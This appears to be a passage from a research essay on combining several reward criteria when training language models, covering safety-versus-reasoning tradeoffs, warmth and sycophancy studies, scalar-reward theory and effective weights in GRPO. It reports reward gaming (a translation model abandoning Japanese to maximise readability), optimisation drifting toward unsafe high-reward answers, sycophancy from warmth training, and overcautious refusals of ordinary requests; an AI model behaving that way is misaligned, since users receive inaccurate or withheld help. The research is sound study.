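Some AI judges still separate criteria well. *LLM Judges Can Encode More About Summary Quality Than Their Scores Report* (2026) compared two judges, based on Gemma 3 and Qwen 3.5, with human experts and crowdworkers who scored summaries on coherence, consistency, fluency and relevance. It measured how closely scores on different criteria matched using Krippendorff's alpha, which is 1 when two sets of scores are identical and about 0 when they agree no more than they would by chance. Alpha between pairs of criteria averaged 0.10 for one judge and 0.06 for the other, close to the experts' average and far below the crowdworkers'. However,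 the judges did not group the criteria as the experts did. The experts' coherence scores moved with their relevance scores, and their consistency scores moved with their fluency scores.

### Correctness and coherence in HelpSteer2

In HelpSteer2, correctness ratings correlate at 0.94 with helpfulness ratings, and coherence ratings at 0.50. These are correlations between observed ratings, whereas Haberman's test requires true-score correlations. Helpfulness is also rated separately, not calculated as a total of the other ratings. The test can still be adapted if errors are unrelated, because the squared correlation between a true criterion score and observed helpfulness is then the squared observed correlation divided by the criterion's reliability. Under the adapted test, a criterion is worth keeping if its reliability exceeds its observed correlation with helpfulness.

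If one takes the final kappas of 0.79 for correctness and 0.43 for coherence as reliabilities, pooling three raters would raise them to about 0.92 and 0.69. Correctness then narrowly fails (0.92 against 0.94) and coherence passes (0.69 against 0.50). Both results are uncertain because selecting for agreement inflated the reliabilities, and because the same people rated every attribute, so a halo effect may explain part of the 0.94. Passing also doesn't mean that coherence deserves a large weight, since nearly all the answers were coherent.

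In the original HelpSteer, the same correlations were 0.85 for correctness and 0.63 for coherence. Wang and colleagues attribute the change to the stronger models that wrote the newer answers. Once almost every answer is coherent, coherence can't explain much of the difference in helpfulness, and correctness explains more. Using three raters instead of one also reduces noise, which could account for some of the rise for correctness but not for the fall for coherence. The raters' guidelines were largely the same, so these correlations reflect the particular set of answers at least as much as the qualities themselves, and training changes the answers.

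### Safety, helpfulness and reasoning

*Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Bai, Jones and colleagues at Anthropic, 2022) reports an early example of conflict between criteria. The team collected separate comparisons for helpfulness and harmlessness. Reward models trained on only one kind did worse than chance on the other, because a refusal is usually the best reply to a harmful request and the worst reply to an ordinary one. A reward model trained on both kinds could learn to tell the requests apart, and larger models handled the mixture better. After training, large models also scored higher on standard language tests, while small models scored lower.

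Researchers call the loss of other abilities an alignment tax, or a safety tax when safety training causes it. *A Comprehensive Survey on Trustworthiness in Reasoning with Large Language Models* (2025) describes losses in translation, reading comprehension and question answering after reinforcement learning from human feedback. It defines the safety tax as an inevitable loss and notes that a small loss remains even with methods for reducing it.

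Safety training can greatly reduce the accuracy of reasoning models, which write out a long chain of thought before answering. Huang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Safety Tax*, fine-tuned one such model, s1.1-32B, on 1,000 examples of refusing harmful requests. The share of harmful answers fell from 60.4 to 0.8 percent, but average accuracy on three mathematics and science tests fell from 63.4 to 32.5 percent. Training instead on refusals that came with long chains of thought lowered accuracy by only 7 points but left 30.8 percent of answers harmful. Conversely, the earlier training that turned the base model into s1.1-32B had improved its accuracy but raised its share of harmful answers from 16.7 to 60.4 percent.

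These figures come from training in stages, first on reasoning and then on safety, with no reasoning examples in the second stage, so they don't show that a combined reward would force the same choice. The refusals in the harsher dataset also came with short, fixed chains of thought, which may have taught the model to think less.

Xie, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Safety Tax via Distribution-Grounded Refinement in Large Reasoning Models*, tested whether unfamiliar wording caused the safety tax. They had a smaller model, s1.1-7B, rewrite the safety examples in its own words, then trained it on the rewritten examples. Before safety training, the model averaged 57.8 percent on reasoning tests and gave safe answers 38.3 percent of the time.

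| Safety dataset | Reasoning, original wording | Reasoning, own wording | Safety, original wording | Safety, own wording |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DirectRefusal | 18.5 | 48.7 | 99.5 | 96.3 |
| STAR-1 | 40.7 | 44.1 | 98.4 | 98.1 |
| R1-ACT | 21.1 | 42.3 | 98.4 | 98.4 |

With DirectRefusal, the harsher dataset from the earlier study, rephrasing avoided about three-quarters of the loss in reasoning but lowered safety by 3 points. So most of the apparent conflict between safety and reasoning came from training on another model's text. But rephrasing helped only a little with STAR-1, and with all three datasets the model still scored 9 to 16 points lower on reasoning than before.

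Sun, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *SAVeR²*, give a mathematical account of when such losses occur. Let u be the direction in which a small change to the model's parameters improves safety fastest, and v the same for reasoning. A small step along u changes reasoning performance by approximately:

step size × (u · v)

A positive dot product means that the safety update also helps reasoning, and a negative one means that it hurts. When the product is negative, Sun and colleagues remove the part of u that points against v:

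corrected u = u − ((u · v) / |v|²) × v

For example, if u = (1, −1) and v = (0, 1), the dot product is −1 and the corrected direction is (1, 0). The step no longer hurts reasoning, but it achieves only half of the original safety improvement. Reasoning is protected only approximately, and only for small steps. Sun and colleagues also kept training on reasoning problems, choosing those that conflicted least with safety. They found that safety improved without a loss of general reasoning in models with 1.5 billion to 671 billion parameters. On this account, how much two criteria conflict depends on the model's current parameters and the examples in the batch.

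### Warmth and accuracy

Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher (2026), in *Training language models to be warm can reduce accuracy and increase sycophancy*, studied a conflict between warmth and accuracy. They rewrote the answers in real conversations to be warmer, aiming to keep the content the same, and fine-tuned five models, from Llama-8b to GPT-4o, on the rewritten conversations. On questions about general knowledge, common misconceptions, conspiracy theories and medicine, the warm models' error rates were 7.4 percentage points higher on average. The gap grew to 11.9 points when the user expressed sadness.

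The researchers also fine-tuned three of the models on cold rewrites of the same conversations. The cold models' error rates ranged from 13 points lower to 3 points higher than those of the original models, which suggests that warmth, rather than fine-tuning in general, caused the damage. Scores on standard tests of broad knowledge and mathematics barely changed for four of the five warm models, so a developer who checked only those tests could have missed the problem.

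*Empathy Is Not the Scapegoat for Declines in Factuality and Reliability* (2026) disputes this explanation. Shi, Mehreen and colleagues built a dataset about ten times as large from the same kind of conversations and added a control group trained on the original answers, with their tone unchanged. On three models of about 8 billion parameters, this neutral training often did at least as much damage as warm training. For example, Llama's accuracy on TruthfulQA, the test of common misconceptions, fell from 0.74 to 0.65 with either kind of training. When they used training data that matched the tested tasks, most of the losses shrank, and warm training left Llama's TruthfulQA score unchanged.

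The two controls used different models and amounts of data, which may explain why their results seem to contradict each other. The cold control used much less training and three models that, where their sizes are known, have at least 32 billion parameters. Small models may lose more from any fine-tuning on chat data.

Shi and colleagues' own results also suggest that warm training does some harm. On MASK, a test of whether a model contradicts its own beliefs under pressure, warm training lowered honesty in all three models, by 0.23, 0.09 and 0.13, even with task-matched data. Models trained to vary their tone by task, warm for emotional support and firm when correcting a false belief, scored higher than the warm ones. The test has only 125 questions, but both results held for all three models. A single preliminary run used an empathy-focused reward, which is closer to what a developer choosing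 a reward would face. Empathy improved, but factual recall and honesty declined.

Varying the tone also let some criteria improve together. Llama's rate of safe answers rose from 0.81 to 0.89, its score on a counseling test rose slightly, and its rate of resisting agreement with users' opinions rose from 3.7 to 9.6 percent. Its code-writing and honesty scores fell. Still, part of the conflict between warmth and accuracy seems to come from using one tone for every prompt, just as part of the conflict between helpfulness and harmlessness comes from failing to tell requests apart.

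### Conflicts that better training can remove

Some conflicts are inherent in the task. If a patient asks for the exact steps of a procedure that is dangerous without supervision, an answer can't be complete without including steps that make it unsafe. A more capable model can offer a better alternative, but someone still has to decide how much completeness to give up for safety. Other conflicts exist only because the model isn't good enough. Answer A is safe and accurate but incomplete, and a better model might write an answer that scores 0.95 on all three criteria. That answer would beat A and B on every criterion, and the average, the minimum and the safety-first rule would all rank it above C.

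A conflict between criteria is removable when the model's answers fall short of the Pareto front, meaning they could improve on one criterion without getting worse on another. The developer can then improve the data or the model before worrying much about weights. Once the answers are on the front, the combining rule determines which criterion is sacrificed to improve another.

The definition of a criterion can also create or remove a conflict. In the example above, completeness conflicts with safety if it means including everything the patient asked for, but not if it means including everything the patient can safely use. The second definition moves the decision about safety into the completeness score, so the tradeoff is still there but harder to see.

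Rephrasing the safety examples removed much of the loss in reasoning, which shows that some conflicts can be reduced. It is harder to show by experiment that a conflict is built in, because a method nobody has tried might remove it. Using a larger model doesn't reliably remove conflicts either. It helped with helpfulness and harmlessness in 2022, but Ibrahim and colleagues found that making models warmer had a drawback at every size they tested. Those models were released in 2024, so the drawback could be smaller or larger in current ones.

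### Why correlated criteria come apart in training

Combining accuracy, completeness and safety into one reward can cause problems even when they are strongly correlated in a dataset. Training makes the highest-scoring answers more common, and those can be the rare answers that do well on one quality but not another.

Suppose that out of every 1,000 answers a model gives, 495 are poor and score 0.2 on every criterion, 495 are good and score 0.7 on every criterion, and 10 are like answer C, with 1.0 for accuracy, 1.0 for completeness and 0.3 for safety. Safety then has a correlation of 0.96 with each of the other criteria. The reward is the average score, which is 0.70 for a good answer and 0.77 for one like C. One way to optimize this reward is to sample several answers and keep the one with the highest reward. Sampling more answers optimizes the reward more strongly.

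| Answers sampled | Chance that the chosen answer is like C | Average reward | Average safety |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1% | 0.45 | 0.45 |
| 4 | 4% | 0.67 | 0.65 |
| 64 | 47% | 0.73 | 0.51 |
| 1,000 | nearly 100% | 0.77 | 0.30 |

At first, safety rises with the reward, because choosing the best of four answers mostly avoids poor ones. With more sampling, the reward keeps rising but safety falls to below its level with no optimization. This happens even though none of the ratings is wrong. The correlation mostly reflects the difference between poor and good answers. Once the poor answers are gone, the choice that matters is between good answers and answers like C, and the correlation is a weak guide to that choice.

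Reinforcement learning can go further than sampling because it changes which answers the model produces. It can make common the kinds of answers that were too rare to appear in the dataset. A strong correlation in the original ratings is therefore weak evidence about what will happen after long training, though it is better evidence about the effect of a small amount of optimization.

Dropping an overlapping criterion has a similar risk, because a criterion that is redundant for most answers can still decide the outcome for a few. *Evaluating Deep Research Agents on Expert Consulting Work* (2026) examined 210 attempts at consulting tasks, scored on five criteria. The scores overlapped so much that the rubric probably measured only two or three underlying qualities; data integrity and correct execution, for example, correlated at 0.74. Yet each criterion still contributed to the decision to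 accept or reject an attempt, three of them mainly by blocking attempts near the threshold.

Tracking the correlation during training may not reveal the problem either. Jiang and Raymond (2018), in *The Use of Multivariate Generalizability Theory to Evaluate the Quality of Subscores*, imagine two scores that correlate at 0.90. Raising one score by half a standard deviation for half of the people lowers the correlation only to 0.873. If training raised completeness by that much for half of a model's answers and left safety unchanged, a developer watching the correlation would hardly notice. The average score on each criterion would show the change, if the developer had kept the scores separate.

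The correlation between two criteria is more informative when calculated among only the answers with the highest rewards, using new answers from the model in training. In the invented dataset, completeness and safety correlate at +0.96 across all 1,000 answers, but at −1 across the 505 with the highest rewards.

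## When a single number can represent several goals

A developer who trains with one reward needs a number that ranks answers as the developer would, even when the answers do well on different criteria. Researchers disagree about whether such a number always exists. Much depends on whether it has to rank single answers or a model's average performance over many answers.

### The dispute over scalar reward

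In *Reward is enough*, Silver, Singh and colleagues (2021) proposed that maximizing a scalar reward, meaning a single number, is enough to produce intelligence and related abilities such as perception, language and social intelligence. In one of their examples, an agent that gets +1 for each round pebble it collects might learn to navigate, use tools and persuade people to help, all to collect more pebbles. They accept that an agent can have several objectives, but say that "a scalar reward signal can represent weighted combinations of objectives", as well as attitudes to risk. They regard methods that use several rewards as solutions to special cases.

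Vamplew, Smith and colleagues (2021) reply in *Scalar reward is not enough* that a single reward is the special case, because a method that handles any number of rewards also handles one, but not the other way around. They also object that weighted sums cannot select some Pareto optimal options, and that no single number can represent certain rankings, such as a strict order of priority among criteria. They add that separate rewards make it easier to adapt an agent when its goals change.

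The two sides disagree less than their papers' titles suggest. Vamplew and colleagues agree that a single reward is enough for some abilities, including imitation and learning knowledge. They describe evolution as having one objective, reproduction, and producing animals with separate drives for food, water and company. They concede that an artificial agent trained on one reward might also develop several internal rewards, but they think it is more practical to build them in.

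The two mathematical objections bear on what a developer should do with scores for accuracy, completeness and safety, and readers can check those objections against theorems. Whether reward can produce general intelligence doesn't settle how to use the scores.

### What a preference must satisfy

In the 1940s, John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern worked out when a single number can represent someone's preferences under uncertainty. The preferences are over gambles, such as a 60 percent chance of answer A and a 40 percent chance of answer C. A language model in effect offers its users gambles of this kind, because it picks its words partly at random. Bowling, Martin and colleagues (2022), in *Settling the Reward Hypothesis*, state the four conditions, or axioms, which in plain words are:

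- **Completeness.** Of any two options, either one is better or they are equally good.
- **Transitivity.** If X is at least as good as Y, and Y at least as good as Z, then X is at least as good as Z.
- **Independence.** If X is better than Y, then a coin flip between X and Z is better than a coin flip between Y and Z, even if the coin is biased.
- **Continuity.** If X is better than Y, and Y is better than Z, then some gamble between X and Z is exactly as good as Y.

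Preferences satisfy all four axioms if and only if each outcome can be assigned a number, its utility, such that preferred options always have higher average utility. These numbers are unique except for the choice of zero and unit.

Reinforcement learning often adds a further restriction. The agent receives a reward at each step, and the reward is Markovian, meaning that it depends only on the latest step. Bowling and colleagues proved that such a reward can represent a preference if and only if the preference also satisfies a fifth axiom, which they call temporal γ-indifference. The utility of a sequence then has the form:

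utility of (step, then the rest) = reward for the step + γ × utility of the rest

The discount γ lies between 0 and 1 and can differ from step to step. Because γ is never negative, an earlier step cannot reverse the ranking of what comes after it. Suppose a patient should get exactly one warning about a medicine in a conversation. A warning in the second message is then good if the first message had none, but bad if the first already had one. This breaks the fifth axiom, so a reward that scores each message without seeing the others cannot express this preference.

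The fifth axiom matters less when raters score a whole answer. Bowling and colleagues point out that the first four axioms are enough if the reward can depend on everything that has happened so far, and a reward model bases its score on the full prompt and answer. A single reward can therefore represent a developer's preferences over complete answers if those preferences satisfy the first four axioms.

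### Absolute priorities

Giving one criterion absolute priority violates continuity. Suppose a developer ranks policies by average safety and uses the other criteria only to break ties. Answer A scored 0.9 for accuracy, 0.4 for completeness and 0.9 for safety, and C scored 1.0, 1.0 and 0.3. A′ is a version of A with completeness raised to 0.5. The developer prefers A′ to A, and A to C, so continuity requires some gamble between A′ and C that is exactly as good as A. No such gamble exists. Even a one-in-a-billion chance of C lowers average safety below 0.9, which makes the gamble worse than A. With no chance of C, the result is A′, which is better than A.

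Vamplew and colleagues are therefore right that a single number cannot represent an absolute priority of this kind. Bowling and colleagues cite 1953 work by Melvin Hausner, who dropped the continuity assumption and obtained a utility made up of several numbers.

A single number can come close, however. If scores come in steps of 0.1, this reward ranks individual answers by safety first:

R = 100 × safety + accuracy + completeness

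One step of safety is worth 10 points and the other two criteria together are worth at most 2, so the reward departs from the absolute priority of safety only when the outcome is uncertain. A scores 91.3, A′ scores 91.4 and C scores 32.0, so the reward favors a gamble between A′ and C over a certain A if the chance of C is below about 1 in 600.

Probably few developers would object to this in principle, though they might want a smaller chance of harm. Almost any useful medical answer has a tiny chance of harming someone. A developer who accepted any loss of accuracy and completeness to avoid that risk would end up with a model that says very little.

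A limit on an average also breaks the axioms. Bowling and colleagues show this for constrained problems, in which an agent maximizes one average score while keeping another above a threshold. For example, a developer might want the highest average completeness with average safety of at least 0.6. Answer B, which scored 0.6 on everything, meets the limit and C does not, so B is better than C. If each is mixed half and half with A, the mixture with B has average completeness of 0.5. The mixture with C has average completeness of 0.7 and average safety of exactly 0.6, so it meets the limit and is better. Mixing in A has reversed the preference between B and C, which violates independence.

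The same goal violates continuity. The half-and-half mixture of A and C is better than B, and B is better than C. But adding any more C to the mixture takes it below the limit, so no gamble between the mixture and C is exactly as good as B.

A limit on each answer avoids this problem. The developer can give a reward of 0 to every answer with safety below 0.6, and give every other answer its completeness score. A then gets 0.4, B gets 0.6 and C gets 0. The average of these rewards satisfies all four axioms.

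### Answers that are hard to rank

The completeness axiom fails when someone thinks that neither of two options is better and that they are not equally good. Chang (2017) argues in *Hard Choices* that many choices are hard for this reason. In such a choice, each option is better in some relevant respects, but neither seems at least as good as the other overall.

Her main argument uses a small improvement. Someone tastes a lemon sorbet and an apple pie and finds neither tastier. If the two were equally tasty, anything that made the pie tastier would also make it tastier than the sorbet. But the person may add whipped cream, find the pie tastier than before, and still find neither dessert tastier than the other. In that case, the original desserts were not equally tasty.

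Perhaps one of them really was tastier and the person couldn't tell. Chang replies that people are the authorities on what tastes better to them at the moment, within a margin of error, and that one can make the improvement larger than this margin. She extends the point to a patient choosing between a week of severe pain and a year of moderate headaches. In *AI Agents and Hard Choices*, Wang (2025) agrees with Chang that such choices are not hard merely because people lack information, but notes that a minority of philosophers disagree.

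Chang calls options of this kind "on a par", and distinguishes being on a par from lacking a common unit. No unit measures both a slice of apple pie and a lifetime achievement, but the achievement clearly contributes more to a person's well-being. Similarly, accuracy and safety have no common unit, but raters can still rank most answers and struggle only with certain pairs.

Answers A and C could be such a pair. Suppose a doctor thinks that neither is better, and still thinks so after A's completeness rises from 0.4 to 0.45. No single reward can represent this judgment, because if A and C have the same reward, the improved A must have a higher reward than C. Pairwise comparisons can't reveal the problem either, because a doctor who finds the answers on a par and picks each half the time produces the same data as one who finds them equally good. The reward model learns equal rewards in both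 cases.

In *Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning*, Abel, Ho and Harutyunyan (2024) conclude that writing down a reward rules out goals with incomparable values. They recommend understanding this limitation and considering other ways to describe goals, but not abandoning rewards. One alternative is to use a range of weights instead of a single set, and to count one answer as better than another only if every weighting in the range favors it. If the weight on safety ranges from 1 to 1.5 times the weight on each of the other criteria, C beats both A and the improved A at the low end and loses to both at the high end, so neither has a settled ranking against C. The improved A beats the original throughout the range, so this method reproduces the doctor's judgments.

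A system has to act whether or not its options are comparable. Wang describes how self-driving cars choose a path at every moment by adding up weighted penalties for safety, comfort, progress and energy use. Engineers set the weights through test scenarios, and nobody claims that the weights express a considered view on how to distribute risk among people. Hospitals also need a ranking of patients when a donated liver becomes available, and a rule might calculate it as medical urgency minus a penalty for distance. Researchers simulated hundreds of such rules and discarded those that did worse than another rule on every measure. Each remaining rule still produces a single ranking for every liver, but the researchers left policymakers to choose which rule to adopt.

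This is a good reason for a developer to accept a complete ranking during training, but it doesn't show that the ranking is correct. Wang distinguishes picking an option arbitrarily, which is fine when choosing between Lisbon and Barcelona for a holiday, from resolving a serious choice through deliberation. Training on one reward can instead turn a small difference in reward into the same choice for everyone. C's average score was only about 0.03 above A's, yet with enough training on that average, nearly every patient would get C. *Ruth Chang* (2026), an interview in Oxford's student newspaper Cherwell, describes such forced rankings as a distortion of values that becomes misalignment at scale. Chang wants AI systems to recognize hard choices and present them to people, who can then commit to one option.

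A language model can do this within its answer by explaining what A and C would each involve and asking the patient which matters more. If raters like such answers, a single reward can encourage the model to give them, so a complete ranking of answers doesn't force the model to choose between A and C for the patient. Wang accepts that advanced language models can say that a choice is hard, but argues that referring decisions to people isn't enough in many settings, such as driving, where a self-driving car has no time to ask.

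Keeping the scores separate doesn't identify hard choices either. Wang points out that two options can both be Pareto optimal even when one is obviously better. For example, eating a piece of cake is better than preventing the Holocaust in one respect, so both options are Pareto optimal. A and C would both remain on the Pareto front whether the doctor found them on a par, found them equally good or clearly preferred one.

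### Rules for average scores

A combining rule can apply to a whole policy instead of a single answer. One takes the average accuracy, completeness and safety of everything the model writes and then combines the averages, for example by taking the lowest. Skalse and Abate (2024), in *On the Limitations of Markovian Rewards*, asked when ordinary training on one Markovian reward can replace such a rule. According to their Theorem 1, it can do so only if the rule ranks policies in the same order as a weighted sum:

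w₁J₁ + w₂J₂ + … + wₖJₖ

Here J₁ to Jₖ are the policy's average total scores on the k criteria, with later steps discounted if there are several.

The theorem rules out ranking policies by their lowest average, by average safety first, or by how many averages reach a threshold. It also rules out maximizing one average subject to a limit on another. The only exceptions are cases where the rule hardly matters. For example, if safety always has the lowest average, a developer can replace the lowest-average rule with a reward for safety alone. Skalse and Abate compare the theorem to a 1955 result by the economist John Harsanyi, who showed that if a group is indifferent between two gambles whenever every member is, the group's utility must be a weighted sum of the members' utilities.

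The medical answers show why the theorem holds for the lowest average. Suppose a model gives A 60 percent of the time and C 40 percent of the time. Its average scores are:

- accuracy: 0.6 × 0.9 + 0.4 × 1.0 = 0.94
- completeness: 0.6 × 0.4 + 0.4 × 1.0 = 0.64
- safety: 0.6 × 0.9 + 0.4 × 0.3 = 0.66

The mixture's lowest average is 0.64, compared with 0.4 for a model that always gives A and 0.3 for one that always gives C, so the mixture ranks above both. No single reward can produce this ranking, because the mixture's average reward is 0.6 times the reward for A plus 0.4 times the reward for C, which can't be higher than both of those rewards.

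By the same arithmetic, B never wins under a weighted sum. The mixture beats B on every criterion, so its weighted sum is higher than B's for any positive weights. Since the mixture's sum lies between those of A and C, at least one of A and C must have a higher sum than B.

Theorem 1 requires the reward to rank all policies as the rule does. If only the best policy had to match, the problem would be trivial whenever that policy involves no randomness. A developer who wants B could give B a reward of 1 and everything else 0. Skalse and Abate chose the stricter requirement because training rarely finds the best possible policy, so the reward also has to rank the imperfect ones correctly. The trivial solution also assumes that the developer already knows the best answer, which leaves little reason to collect ratings.

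Developers can still train on these rules despite the theorem. Skalse and Abate outline a method for any rule U that changes smoothly with the averages. Each update follows a weighted sum in which criterion i has the weight ∂U/∂Jᵢ, the rate at which U increases as that criterion's average Jᵢ rises. These weights change as the model improves. With a smoothed version of the lowest-average rule, for example, most of the weight goes to whichever criterion currently has the lowest average.

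### One answer or the average of many

The lowest of an answer's scores is a single number, so a developer can use it as the reward, like any other function of the scores. Theorem 1 does not rule this out, because it concerns a different objective, the minimum of a policy's average scores.

| Policy | Average accuracy, completeness, safety | Minimum of the averages | Average of the minimums |
|---|---|---|---|
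| Always A | 0.90, 0.40, 0.90 | 0.40 | 0.40 |
| Always B | 0.60, 0.60, 0.60 | 0.60 | 0.60 |
| Always C | 1.00, 1.00, 0.30 | 0.30 | 0.30 |
| A 60%, C 40% | 0.94, 0.64, 0.66 | 0.64 | 0.36 |

The mixture is the best of these policies if we average the ratings for each quality and then take the lowest average. If we instead take the lowest rating for each response and then average those, B is the best and the mixture is worse than always giving A.

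Hayes, Verstraeten and colleagues (2021), in *Expected Scalarised Returns Dominance*, describe both objectives in general terms. If u is the combining rule and r the list of scores, they are:

- utility of the average: u(average of r)
- average of the utility: average of u(r)

The utility of the average payout and the average utility of the payouts are always equal for a weighted sum, but under other rules they can rank the options differently. In one of the paper's examples, a person chooses between two lotteries that pay out on two criteria, and values a payout of (x₁, x₂) at x₁² + x₂². The first lottery pays (4, 3) or (2, 3) with equal chances. The second pays (1, 3) with a 90 percent chance and (10, 2) with a 10 percent chance. The first lottery has the higher utility of the average payout, at 18 compared with about 12. The second has the higher average utility, at 19.4 compared with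 19, because squaring makes the rare payout of 10 very valuable.

The choice between the objectives depends on whether the consequences come from the average outcome or from each individual outcome. Hayes and colleagues give the example of a power plant that must limit its pollution. If the law sets a total for the year, a clean day can offset a dirty one, so the utility of the average is appropriate. But if the plant pays a fine for each day above a limit, the average of the utility is appropriate. The same objective applies to a patient who gets one chance at a treatment.

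Most people who ask a language model for advice are affected only by the answer they get. With the mixture of A and C, average safety is 0.66, but 40 percent of users get an answer with a safety score of 0.3, and the cautious answers given to others don't help them. For qualities that matter to each user, the average of the utility is the better objective. Standard training optimizes this average when each answer gets one reward. The utility of the average makes more sense for quantities that matter only in total, such as the cost of running the model or how evenly its recommendations are spread among businesses.

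The same distinction helps assess Silver and colleagues' claim that one reward can represent attitudes to risk. A second theorem by Skalse and Abate shows that this is generally false for reward functions that depend only on the latest step. Suppose the total reward from one such function measures money. Under mild conditions, no other such function can rank every possible sequence of steps in the same order while valuing each additional dollar less than the last. A function that keeps the same order can change only the unit and zero point.

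Skalse and Abate note an exception for tree-shaped environments, where every sequence of choices leads to its own endpoint. Text generation has this shape, because each sequence of words produces a different text. They give the exception little weight because building the right reward requires detailed knowledge of the environment, and that reward would not carry over to a different environment. This is a serious problem for a robot that has to explore an unfamiliar building, but a much smaller one for a developer who scores finished answers and can combine the scores with the same formula for every prompt.

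The restriction matters again when a model works as an agent on a long task and gets a reward at each step. Skalse and Abate imagine an agent that can choose an action to gain one point on either of two criteria. If the goal is to keep the lower of the two totals high, the best action depends on the points collected so far, which a reward for the latest step doesn't include. The developer can instead let the reward depend on a record of the running totals, or score the whole task at the end, though the agent then gets feedback less often.

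No method of stating goals avoids such compromises entirely. *On the Expressivity of Objective-Specification Formalisms in Reinforcement Learning* (Subramani, Williams and colleagues, 2023) compared 17 of them and found none that was both more expressive than the rest and easy to optimize with current techniques. It describes arbitrary functions of everything an agent does as generally intractable. Single answers are easier to handle, because PPO and GRPO need only a number for each sampled answer and work the same way whatever formula produced it.

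### Which tradeoffs a weighted sum can reach

Vamplew and colleagues also objected that weighted sums miss some Pareto optimal options. This is true if policies are deterministic, meaning they always give the same answer to the same prompt. Among deterministic policies, always giving A, always giving B and always giving C are Pareto optimal, but no weighting selects B.

Qiu, Zhang and colleagues (2024) prove in *Traversing Pareto Optimal Policies* that, if policies can be random, every Pareto optimal policy maximizes some weighted sum of the goals with positive weights, and every policy that maximizes such a sum is Pareto optimal. Grand-Clément (2026), in *Robust Markov Decision Processes*, gives the same result for criteria that differ only in how they score what happens, as when raters score the same answers for accuracy, completeness and safety.

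To see why, we can plot each policy's average scores as a point. Mixing two policies gives a point on the straight line between them, so the attainable points form a solid shape with flat faces and no dents. Weighted sums miss only options that would lie in a dent. B lies in one when only deterministic policies are allowed, but once mixtures are allowed, the mixture of A and C beats B, so B is no longer Pareto optimal.

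Language models usually sample their answers, so they are random policies. Even without sampling, a model can give answers like A to some prompts and answers like C to others, which affects its average scores in much the same way as choosing between them at random. So the objection has little force if you judge a model by its average scores. But a developer may want B because no user then gets an answer that scores 0.3 for safety, and average scores don't capture that benefit.

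The minimum of the averages lacks the guarantee that weighted sums have. Grand-Clément shows that at least one of the policies this rule ranks highest is Pareto optimal, but others may not be, and that the rule doesn't rank every Pareto optimal policy highest. The problem is that it ignores improvements on any criterion except the lowest-scoring one. The minimum of a single answer's scores has the same weakness: an answer with scores of 0.8, 0.4 and 0.7 has the same minimum as A, although it isn't Pareto optimal. Adding a small fraction of the average score to the minimum breaks such ties in A's favor.

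Even when weighted sums can reach every tradeoff, weights can be a poor way to choose one. If accuracy and completeness each have a weight of 1, the best policy switches from always giving C to always giving A when the weight on safety, w, passes 7/6. At exactly 7/6, every mixture of the two scores equally well, so a developer who wanted the 60–40 mixture could not get it by adjusting w. Qiu and colleagues describe this as a general problem when several Pareto optimal policies lie on the same flat face.

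In practice the switch is less abrupt, because training of the InstructGPT kind penalizes the model for moving too far from where it started. If β is the strength of the penalty, and the starting model gives A and C equally often, the best policy gives them in the ratio:

chance of A / chance of C = exp((reward of A − reward of C) / β)

A 60–40 mixture then requires a reward gap of about 0.41β. The developer can reach this mixture by adjusting w, but the tradeoff a given w produces also depends on β and the starting model.

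Qiu and colleagues prefer a different rule, Tchebycheff scalarization. For each criterion, it measures how far a policy falls short of the best attainable score and multiplies the shortfall by a weight. It then selects the policy whose largest weighted shortfall is smallest. Different weights can select different points on a flat face, and the rule can also select the deterministic policies that weighted sums miss. Among the three medical answers, the best scores are 1.0 for accuracy, 1.0 for completeness and 0.9 for safety. With equal weights, the largest shortfall is 0.6 for A, 0.4 for B and 0.6 for C, so the rule selects B. If the model can mix answers and the rule applies to its averages, the 60–40 mixture has a largest shortfall of 0.36, so the rule selects the mixture over B. A developer who wants B would have to apply the rule to each answer separately.

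## How a weighted sum divides influence among criteria

Adding up scores for accuracy, completeness and safety with equal weights does not necessarily give the three criteria equal influence on training. A criterion's actual influence, or effective weight, depends on its written weight, the units of its scores, how much the scores vary from answer to answer, how confidently the judge scores, and how many answers already meet the criterion.

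### Scale, spread and overlap

The simplest cause is a difference in units. Suppose raters score safety out of 10 and the other two criteria out of 1, and the developer adds the three scores. Answer A wins with 10.3, ahead of B with 7.2 and C with 5.0, but C would win if all three scores ran from 0 to 1.

Criteria rated on a common scale can still have unequal influence, because raters may use only a small part of the scale. If every answer scores between 0.85 and 0.90 on a criterion, that criterion can hardly change which answer gets the highest reward. *Ratings and rankings* (2011) gives the example of a dean who scores faculty members on publications, teaching and administration. An activity with widely varying scores can dominate the ranking, even though people take equal weights to mean that the three activities matter equally.

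Ichihara, Jinnai and colleagues (2025), in *MO-GRPO*, worked out the effect for GRPO. They used the correlation between a criterion's scores and the advantage, which shows how closely training follows that criterion. With written weights included, their result for uncorrelated criteria and large groups is:

correlation = written weight × standard deviation of the criterion / standard deviation of the reward

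For two uncorrelated, equally weighted criteria with standard deviations of 1 and 5, the correlations with the combined reward are 0.20 and 0.98. The developer would have to weight the first criterion five times as heavily to give both the same influence. GRPO divides by the group's standard deviation, but this rescales the whole reward and leaves the proportions within it unchanged.

Ichihara and colleagues saw the consequences when they trained small models to translate English into easily readable Japanese. One reward measured accuracy and the other readability, and the readability scores varied more. A Llama model trained with GRPO raised its average readability from 0.67 to 0.90, while its accuracy fell from 0.65 to 0.60. It avoided difficult Japanese words and eventually stopped using Japanese. One of its outputs was a simplified English sentence, which scored 0.99 for readability.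 GPT-4o-mini, used as a judge, rated the trained model's output better than the original model's only 36 percent of the time. When the team standardized each reward before adding them, the figure was 69 percent.

Correlated criteria also gain influence at the expense of the others. Suppose three criteria have equal weights and equal spreads, the first two correlate at 0.8, and the third is uncorrelated with both. The first two each account for 39 percent of the variance in the total, and the third accounts for 22 percent. *Purely analytic composites* (2026) derives this effect for any sum of standardized scores. A rubric with three overlapping items on completeness and one on safety therefore favors completeness, even if all four items have the same written weight.

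A developer can measure these shares directly:

share of criterion i = covariance of wᵢrᵢ with R / variance of R

The shares always add up to 1, but some can be negative. For A, B and C with equal weights, the shares are 79 percent for accuracy, 43 percent for completeness and −21 percent for safety. The negative share means safer answers in this group tend to get lower rewards, so the update works against safety.

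### How decisively the judge scores

AI judges create a further imbalance. *How Reward Gain Imbalance Shapes Ranking* (Fan, Wu and colleagues, 2026) analyzes it for judges that decide whether an answer meets a criterion. A judge's score is the log of the probability it gives to "yes" minus the log of the probability it gives to "no", so a more confident verdict produces a more extreme score.

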